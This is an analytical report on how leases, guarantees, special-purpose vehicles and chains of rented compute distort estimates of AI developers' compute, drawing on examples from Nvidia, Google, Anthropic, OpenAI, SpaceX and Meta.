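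| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million | An amount equal to the debt |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million | An amount equal to the debt |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million | All rent, with no disclosed limit |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million | Rent, up to about $7.8 billion |

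The debt is a poor measure of capacity even within this group. Dividing the $15.2 billion total by Epoch AI's typical shell cost of $14 million per megawatt gives about 1,080 MW, a quarter less than the planned capacity. Loans cover only part of the cost of some buildings, and a developer that already has a site with a power connection can build for less.

Lake Mariner, on the shore of Lake Ontario, shows how the support works. The site was a coal power station and then a bitcoin mine. TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build data centers there, and TeraWulf promised to fund the construction to completion. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf hands it over, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice by five years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity and for running the site.

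If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt. According to Measured AI, Google must take over the lease if the default comes in the first six years and can choose the termination payment only after that. In return for its support, Google received warrants that could give it about 14% of TeraWulf.

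The ten-year leases are worth about $6.7 billion for 366 MW, which is slightly less capacity than Epoch AI lists. The rent averages $670 million a year, or $1.8 million per megawatt, not far above the $1.6 million assumed earlier for a shell. Interest is about $248 million a year, so the project can easily pay its lenders as long as Fluidstack pays its rent. Google guarantees less than half of the rent, which is enough to protect the lenders but not TeraWulf's profit.

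Google's backstop takes effect only when the corresponding lease begins. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building. The $3.2 billion guarantee therefore did not show that 378 MW existed, and Epoch AI notes that investors funded the five projects before construction began. The amount of Google's support in effect would be a better measure of progress, because each increase requires a handover. Even after a handover, a building may still lack racks.

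The leases bind Fluidstack, so these gigawatts are more reliable than those in a letter of intent. Google's support also helps outsiders guess which chips the buildings will hold. In November 2026, Google agreed to back Anthropic's own leases at Hawesville, Kentucky, where TeraWulf is preparing about 401 MW. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, for the first six years, Google can't withdraw from a lease while its TPUs installed there can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment.

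Anthropic had signed the Kentucky leases, worth about $19 billion over 20 years, without Google's help. TeraWulf sought the backstop so that it could borrow against the leases. Although Anthropic was growing fast, its signature alone was apparently not enough for TeraWulf to raise the construction money on acceptable terms. Rent will start between late 2027 and mid-2028, so the site adds nothing to compute estimates for 2026.

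### Nvidia's guarantee for a campus in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports a far bigger project, the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, which SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and lease to OpenAI for 20 years. In mid-August 2026, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that a proposed backstop for OpenAI had fallen from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Nvidia (2026) announced the signed version two days later. Nvidia will support the financing of the land, power and shell for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, with an option on another 3.75 GW. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and the campus will host Nvidia systems, with few exceptions.

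Nvidia could owe at most $105 billion. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* quotes Kress as saying that the guarantees take effect in phases, as data centers become ready for service and the project meets other conditions. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. In November 2026 Kress added that financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment must be under way first, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia's exposure then falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

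The limit works out to $24.7 billion per gigawatt, well above the $14 billion cost of a typical shell. The guarantees also cover power and transmission, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*, and they secure obligations that run for decades. At $1.6 million per megawatt per year, 20 years of rent would total $136 billion.

None of the $105 billion pays for chips. Kress estimated that each generation of equipment on the campus could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from about 1.5 million processors. Nvidia is risking up to $105 billion for the chance to earn more than that from each of several generations. The guarantee doesn't change OpenAI's compute in 2026.

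### Guarantees and rentals for neoclouds

Nvidia also guarantees rent for smaller customers. These guarantees almost quadrupled in three months, from $3.5 billion in July 2026 to about $13 billion in late October. The October figure is Osmonbekov's $118 billion total for all of Nvidia's guarantees, minus the Ohio guarantee.

One such guarantee supports Nscale, a neocloud that rents a former bitcoin mine in Ward County, Texas. Measured AI reports that Nvidia paid for warrants in Nscale with $60 million in cash and a promise to cover up to $860.3 million of the first five years' rent. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and rent them to Microsoft.

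Some of the announced chips will probably have to wait until the site has more power. Van Nieuwerburgh puts a GB300 rack of 72 chips at roughly 142 kilowatts, so all of the chips together would draw about 205 MW. Cooling and other loads, at the ratio Measured AI assumes, would raise the site's total to about 287 MW. Nscale's original lease covered 234 MW, and the landlord doesn't expect to deliver another 89 MW until the second half of 2027. The gap would be smaller if cooling and other loads used less power than Measured AI assumes.

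In September 2025, Nvidia promised to buy CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't take, up to a total of $6.3 billion through 2032. This gives lenders some assurance that CoreWeave's machines will bring in money even if demand weakens. Nvidia pays nothing if CoreWeave sells all its capacity to others. At the price Microsoft pays IREN, $6.3 billion would buy an average of about 100 MW over the period. CoreWeave's order backlog was $99.4 billion in March 2026, so the promise is small compared with what other customers have agreed to buy.

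Nvidia has made a firm commitment to pay Lambda $1.5 billion to rent 18,000 of Nvidia's own chips. Of that, $1.3 billion is for renting 10,000 of the chips over four years.

Nvidia has many such agreements. Its commitments to buy cloud services rose from $13.7 billion to $29 billion in the year to July 2026, according to the financial research service Hudson Labs, and to $32 billion by October. Nvidia says it needs the capacity to design chips and develop its own AI models. At the prices IREN charges Microsoft and Nvidia, which differ by a factor of almost two, $32 billion spread over five years would pay for between 340 MW and 660 MW. At Abilene's density, that is about 300,000 to 570,000 H100e, which would make Nvidia a compute user on nearly the scale of SpaceXAI.

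That compute is real if the chips are running, but it makes Nvidia's sales a weaker sign of outside demand. A neocloud that buys Nvidia's chips and rents them back to Nvidia has not rented those chips to any other customer. Some agreements are harder to classify. Kress described deals in which Nvidia earns revenue from selling the equipment and later takes a share of what the cloud company earns from its customers.

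The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia something of a central bank for companies that buy its chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, breaks the total into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of investments. The $164.5 billion almost certainly includes the $105 billion for the Ohio campus, where OpenAI is the tenant and the first buildings won't open until 2028. Without that campus, support for neoclouds is less than $70 billion, and even that amount combines rent Nvidia might have to pay with capacity it intends to use.

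### Residual-value support for lenders

In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia would provide residual-value support, according to *“消失”的万亿债务* (硅谷101, 2026).

Such support can increase chip purchases without Nvidia spending any cash up front. Suppose lenders, because of this support, let a neocloud leave 20% of a five-year loan at 6% interest unpaid until the end, when either the sale of the chips or Nvidia would cover it. By the loan formula given earlier, the neocloud could then borrow about 18% more, and buy that much more hardware, with the same yearly payments.

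The $500 billion is a target for the whole program. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of data center, including its hardware, at $44 billion. At that rate, $500 billion would pay for about 11 GW, but only if the firms raise all of it and spend none of it on refinancing existing assets.

### The dispute over circular demand

According to Reuters, the Bank of England said in November 2026 that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one place more likely to spread. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, warned that if AI spending fell, Nvidia would lose sales and its stakes in customers would also lose value.

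Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, equal to 20% of its revenue over the same period. That percentage is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of demand that depends on Nvidia's investments. The share could be lower because some of the investments went to companies that buy few or no chips, and AI developers also pay for staff and electricity. It could be higher because a small investment can support much larger purchases. For example, Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion in xAI's chip vehicle alongside $18 billion from others, some of whom might not have invested without Nvidia.

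Critics also cite changes in who buys the chips and how quickly they pay. Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, notes that Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% in the July quarter and its sales to everyone else by 25% (Tunguz (2026)). Over the same period, Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days, and customers owed it $63 billion. Slower payment could mean that some buyers are short of money, but it could also reflect large deliveries late in the quarter or better terms for reliable customers. The chips had left Nvidia in every case. But if buyers are struggling to finance the buildings that will house them, an estimator who assumes that the chips start running one quarter after they ship may be too early.

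Hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-center sales that quarter, according to S&P Global (2026). More than half of the revenue therefore came from companies that don't need Nvidia's help to pay. But hyperscalers buy some of those chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of their demand depends on companies that Nvidia has funded.

Nvidia's executives reply that their customers have enough demand but are short of computing power. Kress called the investments low-risk for Nvidia, and Huang described demand from neoclouds as "off the charts", as Dina reported in October 2026. On this view, Nvidia is helping buyers finance expensive equipment that earns back its cost over several years, as makers of aircraft and farm machinery have long done.

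Suppliers have an interest in saying that demand for their chips is real, but rental prices offer some independent support. A SemiAnalysis index cited by Measured AI shows that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.95 to $2.65 between May 2025 and May 2026. If neoclouds had been buying chips that nobody wanted, they would have competed to rent them out, and the price of an older model like the H100 should have fallen. The index can't rule out subsidized demand, however, because developers could be paying the higher rents with investors' money.

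The developers' own sales are therefore the more important evidence. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and that OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February. Suppliers' investments can't easily explain growth on that scale, since people and companies outside these deals are paying for the models. But the growth doesn't show that revenue will keep up with 20-year commitments.

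Investors had become more doubtful by October. Parekh reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in one week, and that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. Nvidia was in talks to support Firmus, a neocloud that had failed to sell its shares to the public. When a supplier supports a customer that outside investors have refused to fund, its support is more likely to create purchases that would not otherwise happen. The Firmus talks are therefore better evidence for the critics than a guarantee that only lowers the interest rate on a loan lenders would have made anyway.

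Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence of healthy demand, because the largest guarantee had not yet taken effect. The CoreWeave agreement would be a more sensitive test. If Nvidia began buying large amounts of CoreWeave's unsold capacity while rental prices fell, outside customers would no longer want all of the installed chips.

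Evidence up to late 2026 supports the critics' claims that the financing is opaque and that suppliers' support has let some customers buy more than they otherwise could. Rising rents and the developers' revenue fit poorly with the stronger claim that suppliers have largely invented the demand. The dispute therefore makes little difference to estimates of chips already delivered, but it matters much more for forecasts, because a loss of confidence could stop a campus such as PORTS-Pike before anyone orders its equipment.

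## Chains of rented compute

A single data center can involve leases, financing vehicles that own the chips, and suppliers' guarantees. One company then owns the building, another owns the chips, a third sells computing as a cloud service and a fourth runs its models there. Each company reports only its own part, so an outsider's estimate of the compute depends on whose accounts they read.

### Stargate Abilene

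Stargate is OpenAI's program of very large data centers. The campus at Abilene, Texas, was the only one in operation when Epoch AI described it in September 2026. Crusoe, a data-center developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl hold the site. Oracle rents the buildings, buys the chips and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI.

Oracle both owns the chips and sells the cloud service here, so the chain has three links. There are four links in the buildings meant for AI XPV Platform's racks, where a developer such as TeraWulf owns the building, the vehicle owns the chips, Fluidstack runs the site and Anthropic uses it.

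Abilene had about 250,000 H100e in September 2025, or roughly 99,000 GB200 chips. The table's dollar figures for that equipment are illustrations based on the typical costs used earlier, not the companies' own figures. OpenAI's bill is based on $3.30 per chip-hour, the GB200 rental price in an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey.

| Party | What it does | What its accounts show | Illustrative size |
|---|---|---|---|
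| Crusoe and Blue Owl | Hold the site and buildings | Property or an investment, construction debt, rent received | $2.2 billion to build the shell |
| Oracle | Rents the shell, owns the chips, sells the service | Capex on chips, a lease, cloud revenue | $4.6 billion of capex and $250 million a year in rent |
| OpenAI | Uses the chips | A running cost | $2.9 billion a year |

An outsider who added the cost of the shell, Oracle's capex and five years of OpenAI's payments would get about $21 billion for a data center that cost $6.8 billion. OpenAI's payments cover the other two amounts.

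None of these accounts reports the Abilene campus separately. Blue Owl mostly invests other people's money, so much of the cost of the buildings is probably recorded by funds or project companies that publish little. Oracle's capex includes the chips but combines Abilene with every other site.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only through the journalist Ed Zitron, whose figures the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors calculate from those figures that about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft. The payments show that Microsoft sold OpenAI most of its computing in 2025, but not who owned the machines, because Microsoft itself rents some of the computing it sells.

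In a passage of its annual report quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia attributes "a meaningful amount" of its revenue to one AI company that bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company is very likely OpenAI, which may never have ordered a chip directly from Nvidia.

### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic has published more about its rented compute than any other developer that owns few chips. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the registration statement a company needs before selling shares to the American public, and amended it on November 2 and 10.

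In the six months when Anthropic had the $482 million of capex noted earlier, its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion, according to figures Global Data Center Hub took from the filing. Anthropic therefore records nearly all of its computing as a running cost. The same is true of OpenAI, for the same reason.

Compute expense is a better starting point than capex, but it doesn't rise in step with compute. Anthropic's was $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and almost $10 billion in the third (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Higher prices explain part of the increase. Anthropic said $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total went on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic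 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic didn't say how much more short-term capacity cost than long-term capacity. If it cost twice as much, and Anthropic bought none in the second quarter, the $10 billion spent in the third quarter bought as much compute as $7.5 billion would have at long-term prices. Compute would then have grown by about a third, while spending grew by more than three quarters.

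The filings also contain several measures of future spending:

| Measure | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | End of 2025 | $54.6 billion |
| Purchase commitments | June 30, 2026 | $265.6 billion |
| Leases not yet commenced | End of 2025 | $50.2 billion |
| Leases not yet commenced | June 30, 2026 | $321.4 billion |
| Purchases and leases together | November 2 amendment | $895.4 billion |
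| Purchases and leases together | November 10 amendment | $900.9 billion |

Press totals for Anthropic's compute commitments varied widely. In late September, IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), citing Reuters, gave at least $518 billion. A month later, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave up to $750 billion. Anthropic signed new deals in between, but the totals also cover different things. Some leave out chip leases, and some include $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic keeps out of its own table of commitments. Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the filing overlap and can't simply be added.

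Misdated deals can also distort estimates. Forlini describes $417 billion of compute deals as signed on December 31, 2025. Anthropic's purchase commitments on that day were $54.6 billion, so most of those deals must have been signed later.

The payment schedule is more useful than any of the totals. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is 8% of the $900.9 billion total and about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. An estimate that divides the total by the price of a chip would therefore include chips that nobody has designed yet.

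Some of the capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall in the period before October 2027.

Not all the money goes to computing equipment, either. Some power and data-center contracts run for 20 years and require Anthropic to cover the cost of natural gas, with no upper limit. Anthropic describes nearly all of the total as commitments "related to compute and infrastructure", a category that includes both five-year chip leases and 20-year gas supply.

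Much of the money will go to companies that also compete with Anthropic and own shares in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. The Google part rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion a week after the first filing.

Anthropic has started leasing chips itself, under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, and houses them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it. The first building opened in 2026. Anthropic says the aim is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". As a result, it expects leases and capital expenditure to make up more of its spending.

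This will make Anthropic's accounts more informative about compute but harder to compare over time. If Anthropic replaced 100 MW of cloud capacity with 100 MW of leased chips, its reported assets could rise by billions of dollars while its compute stayed the same.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and the 90-day notice

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI unit develops the rival Grok models. The agreement covered all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data center near Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a discount in the first two months. Elon Musk said SpaceX didn't need all the capacity it had built.

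The deal has grown since. Anthropic's draft prospectus put the maximum at $84.5 billion in September, according to IT之家. By late October, further agreements had raised it to $120.5 billion through 2029. At full delivery Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month.

SpaceX disclosed that either side could end the original agreement on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that when staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked about filing the contract publicly, SpaceX cited the short notice period to justify not filing it. Anthropic later disclosed somewhat longer terms, under which neither company can give notice before January 2027 on the first agreement or before March 2027 on the second. The earliest exits are therefore in early April and at the end of May 2027.

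Anthropic is therefore committed to paying at most about $22 billion of the $120.5 billion, or 18%, which assumes the full $3.1 billion every month from November 2026 to May 2027. The rest depends on both companies choosing to continue the deal.

A contract like this can move a large amount of compute between developers without anyone buying a chip. Suppose SpaceX gives notice in January because its own laboratory needs the machines:

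1. Anthropic keeps using the capacity for 90 days and looks for a replacement.
2. In early April SpaceX takes the chips back and assigns them to Grok.
3. Neither company reports any capex for the transfer, Nvidia records no sale, and the data centers can go on drawing the same power.

In May 2026, SpaceX handed over Colossus 1, with roughly 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's data centers held about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, so the handover left SpaceX's own laboratory with about 1.1 million. Because Anthropic gained what SpaceX's laboratory gave up, the difference between the two developers' compute changed by about 560,000 H100e. An estimate based on SpaceX's capex would have attributed all of SpaceX's chips to its own laboratory both before and after the handover.

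Outsiders can detect such a transfer in SpaceX's cloud revenue and Anthropic's compute expense, but only after the quarter ends. SpaceX also described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. If some of the chips had been idle, renting them out increased the compute in use worldwide, again with no new purchase.

Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e if they are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for a range of Nvidia chips in the SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025. Anyone who used the survey's prices to convert Google's spending into chips would overestimate the number of chips.

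Anthropic's original payment of $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100e at Google's price. That fits the description of all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. At $1.45 an hour, the middle of the survey's range, the same payment would rent nearly 1.2 million, about three times as many.

If Anthropic pays the same price as Google for everything it rents, the $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will grow to about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the total with Colossus 1 to almost 2.1 million. SpaceX would be renting well over half of that to Anthropic and Google, so its capex would be a poor guide to the compute behind Grok.

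### Microsoft and Meta as tenants

Epoch AI notes that Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, also buys capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. According to CoreWeave's filings, one unnamed customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% of its roughly $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

That is about $900 million in a quarter, enough to rent 260,000 to 320,000 H100e at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. The actual number is probably lower, because some of the contracts date from years when prices were higher. These chips are normally included in CoreWeave's capex, not Microsoft's.

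If OpenAI runs a model on such a machine through Microsoft, the chain has at least three links, and a fourth if CoreWeave rents the building. OpenAI also has its own contracts with CoreWeave, which account for about 20% of CoreWeave's revenue. An outsider who adds the capacity Microsoft offers to the capacity CoreWeave operates will count some chips twice.

Meta owns far more compute than OpenAI or Anthropic and has no cloud business, yet in 2025 it agreed to rent from four companies:

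| Seller | Reported value | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | To the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | Six years | $1.6 billion |
| Oracle | $20 billion, unconfirmed | Not disclosed | $3.3 billion if six years |
| Nebius | $3 billion | Five years | $0.6 billion |

At full scale, these payments of $7 billion to $8 billion a year would be enough to rent about 600,000 to 680,000 H100e at the $1.34 per hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta. That is more than a quarter of the compute Meta owned at the end of 2025.

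Little of the compute Meta had contracted to rent was running at the end of 2025. CoreWeave reported that only two customers, probably Microsoft and OpenAI, each supplied more than 10% of its revenue in early 2026. If so, Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta rented about 91,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a real chance that it rented none. Counting the contracts at full value when Meta signed them would have overstated its rented compute about sevenfold.

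Google also rents chips to Meta and Anthropic while renting others from SpaceX. An outsider can't tell whether the SpaceX chips will run Google's own models or serve its customers.

### Models sold through other companies' clouds

Many businesses use Claude or OpenAI's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of buying from the developer. The cloud company runs the model in its own data centers and bills the customer. The two companies then divide the money, and how they divide it determines whose accounts include the computing.

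Anthropic records everything the customer pays as its own revenue. It pays the cloud company for the compute and also gives up a share of the revenue. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, by contrast, until 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and Microsoft paid for the compute.

Anthropic reportedly shares about half of the profit that remains after computing costs. If a customer pays $100 for work that costs $40 to compute, that share would be about $30.

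| | Anthropic's method | OpenAI's method before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the developer records | $100 | $20 |
| Compute the developer pays for | $40 | $0 |
| Share it gives the cloud company | $30 | $0 |
| What the developer keeps | $30 | $20 |

The chips do the same work in both columns, but they add $40 to Anthropic's compute expense and nothing to OpenAI's. An estimate based on each developer's compute spending would therefore count the chips only for Anthropic.

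Epoch AI follows each company's treatment and estimates that the choice could change a developer's total by around 10% to 25%. The 10% estimate is for Anthropic, which reportedly paid out $360 million in shared revenue in 2025. If that was 20% to 40% of the relevant sales, those sales totaled roughly $1 billion. They supplied 20% to 25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models, but serving them took only about 10% of its compute because research and training used most of the rest.

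The compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models may equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. In May 2026, Epoch AI had put the upper bound for OpenAI at 50% and Anthropic's figure at roughly 25%. The evidence for both companies is thin.

Using each company's own method of counting cloud-hosted models also affects comparisons between the companies. Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025 put OpenAI 46% ahead of Anthropic. The lead would be about 63% if cloud-hosted models were left out for both, and about 83% if they were included for both, using Epoch AI's high figure for OpenAI.

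Whether to count hosted compute toward a developer's total depends on the purpose of the estimate. Compute that runs a developer's models earns the developer money wherever the machines are, and an estimate of how widely people use those models should include it. But OpenAI can't take Microsoft's machines away from paying customers to train a new model, so those machines add nothing to its research capacity, and a forecast of its next training run should leave them out.

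OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't comparable either. OpenAI estimated that its own accounting method would have cut Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion. OpenAI is a rival, so the amount may be off, but its method would lower Anthropic's figure. Since April 2026 OpenAI has no longer received its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, so its accounts no longer give even a rough indication of how much computing Microsoft is doing.

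### How Google and Meta divide their chips

Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI laboratories use, but each laboratory has to share them with the rest of the company.

Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google had bought by the end of 2025 and estimates that 3.4 million were running. It then calculates the share available to Google DeepMind:

DeepMind's share = c × a + (1 − c) × b

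Here c is the share of Google's AI compute that goes to Google Cloud, a is DeepMind's share of that cloud compute, and b is its share of the rest. Alphabet's finance chief has said that c was about half in 2025. DeepMind gets some of the cloud compute because Google Cloud includes most business use of Gemini, DeepMind's main model. Epoch AI uses 35% for a and 57% for b, which gives DeepMind 46% of Google's AI compute, or about 1.6 million H100e.

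Both a and b involve a lot of guesswork. Google's search, advertising, translation and self-driving businesses all need AI chips, which limits how high b can be. On the other hand, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mainly shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion research budget. Google also pays much less per unit of compute.

SemiAnalysis has estimated that training at DeepMind alone takes 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement, because if half of the compute goes to the cloud business, only 10% remains for the consumer version of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's overall share between 32% and 67%, so the estimate of DeepMind's compute could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of H100e even if the figure for Google's chips were exact.

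Meta's main competing use for its chips is recommendation, which means choosing the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. The recommendation models are now large and profitable enough to justify many chips. Epoch AI estimates that 1.7 million of the 2.3 million H100e Meta owned were running, and that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about 52% of the running total.

Meta's laboratory could have had more than half of the company's AI chips in 2025, even though Meta said early that year that most of its capex would go to its core business. The core business also spends on things other than AI. Suppose 70% of capex was for AI and 51% was for the core business. If the 30% that wasn't for AI all went to the core business, recommendation needed only 21% of capex, or less than a third of the AI spending. The laboratory could have had the rest. Epoch AI allows for a laboratory share of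 anywhere from 33% to 80%.

An internal decision, like a cancellable contract, can move compute without new spending, and it doesn't need another company's agreement. Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI during 2025. If it moved another ten percentage points of its running chips from recommendation systems to its AI lab, the lab would gain about 170,000 H100e, but Meta's capex, leases and debt would not change.

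## How large the errors are and which way they run

Leases, special-purpose vehicles and chains of rented compute can make an estimate wrong in four ways.

| Error | What happens | Estimate for one company | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A company's capex leaves out chips or buildings that it uses | Too low | Too low, unless another company in the total reports them |
| Misattribution | The estimator credits compute to a company that doesn't use it | Too high for that company, too low for the real user | Unchanged |
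| Double counting | The estimator adds up several records of the same chips | Too high | Too high |
| Mistiming | The estimator counts chips before they start work, or some time after | Too high if early, too low if late | Too high if early, too low if late |

One deal can cause more than one error. OpenAI's capex omits the chips it rents from Oracle at Abilene, and an estimator who assumes that owners run their own chips will misattribute them to Oracle.

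Company accounts rarely contain enough detail to correct a misattribution. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, point out that hyperscalers don't separate AI from ordinary cloud services, which probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue.

### A campus that costs $41 billion

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing 1 GW costs about $41 billion. Scaling up his 200 MW example gives $11 billion for the facility, $2 billion for power infrastructure and $28 billion for computing equipment. If, for simplicity, equipment is exactly two thirds of the total, it costs $27.3 billion and the shell (the facility and power infrastructure) costs $13.7 billion.

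An estimator who knows these averages can divide a company's capex by $41 billion to estimate its capacity in gigawatts. The table shows the result for five ways of obtaining the same campus.

| How the user obtains the campus | User's capex | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys everything | $41.0 billion | 1.00 GW | None |
| Takes a finance lease on the shell, counted in full as capex, and buys the equipment | $44.1 billion | 1.08 GW | +8% |
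| Takes an operating lease on the shell and buys the equipment | $27.3 billion | 0.67 GW | −33% |
| Buys the shell and rents the equipment from an SPV | $13.7 billion | 0.33 GW | −67% |
| Rents both from an SPV | $0 | 0 GW | −100% |

Among hyperscalers, estimators probably miss chips most often because of an operating lease on the building shell, which causes them to miss a third of the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh writes in an earlier draft that hyperscalers pay for much of their equipment with their own money, while outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power. Meta's Hyperion campus fits this pattern if Meta buys the servers.

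The finance-lease row uses the same ratio of rent to building cost as the 400 MW example in the section on leases, which gives a 15-year lease a present value of $16.8 billion. Microsoft's definition of capex would include all of it on the day the lease began, but Alphabet's would include none, so the estimate would be 0.67 GW, as with an operating lease.

Meta's definition would spread the error over 15 years, with principal payments rising from about $0.8 billion in the first year to $1.5 billion in the last. Each year, the estimator would count between 0.02 and 0.04 GW of new capacity, even though the campus had not grown.

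### One campus in four sets of records

Suppose a neocloud buys the whole campus and leases it to a hyperscaler for five years, and the hyperscaler sells the computing to an AI developer. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes a site draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment, so the campus has 833 MW of IT power.

The amounts in the next table depend on three assumptions. The chip vendor receives 79% of the equipment budget, in line with the GB200 prices used earlier. The hyperscaler pays $9.7 million per megawatt per year, which is what IREN charges Microsoft. The hyperscaler then charges the developer 20% more, a markup chosen only for illustration.

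| Record | Amount | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue | $21.5 billion | How many chips exist? |
| Neocloud's capex | $41.0 billion | Who owns them? |
| Hyperscaler's lease commitment | $40.4 billion | Who has the right to resell the capacity? |
| Developer's purchase commitment | $48.5 billion | Who will run models on them? |

The four amounts add up to $151.4 billion. Dividing that by $41 billion per GW gives 3.7 GW for a 1 GW campus. An estimator who first converted each amount to gigawatts at the right price would be slightly further off, counting 1 GW from each record and 4 GW in total.

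An estimate should use one kind of record throughout. Estimates of the world's stock of chips should use vendors' sales, and estimates of who owns the chips should use the capex of the companies that buy them. An estimate of how much compute a developer uses should start from its contracts, count only the capacity its suppliers have delivered, and subtract that capacity from the total for any hyperscaler that resells it. Capacity that is contracted but not yet delivered should be counted only in forecasts.

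Adding capex across companies can give an accurate total only if each piece of equipment appears in exactly one company's capex. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, checked this for neoclouds. CoreWeave's annual report classifies its customer contracts as services, so a hyperscaler that rents chips from CoreWeave records an operating expense rather than capex, and adding the two companies' capex counts the chips only once.

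If the contract in the example were a finance lease, the hyperscaler would add about $35.5 billion to its capex, the present value of five years of payments discounted at 4.5%. Adding that to the neocloud's $41 billion would give an estimate of 1.87 GW.

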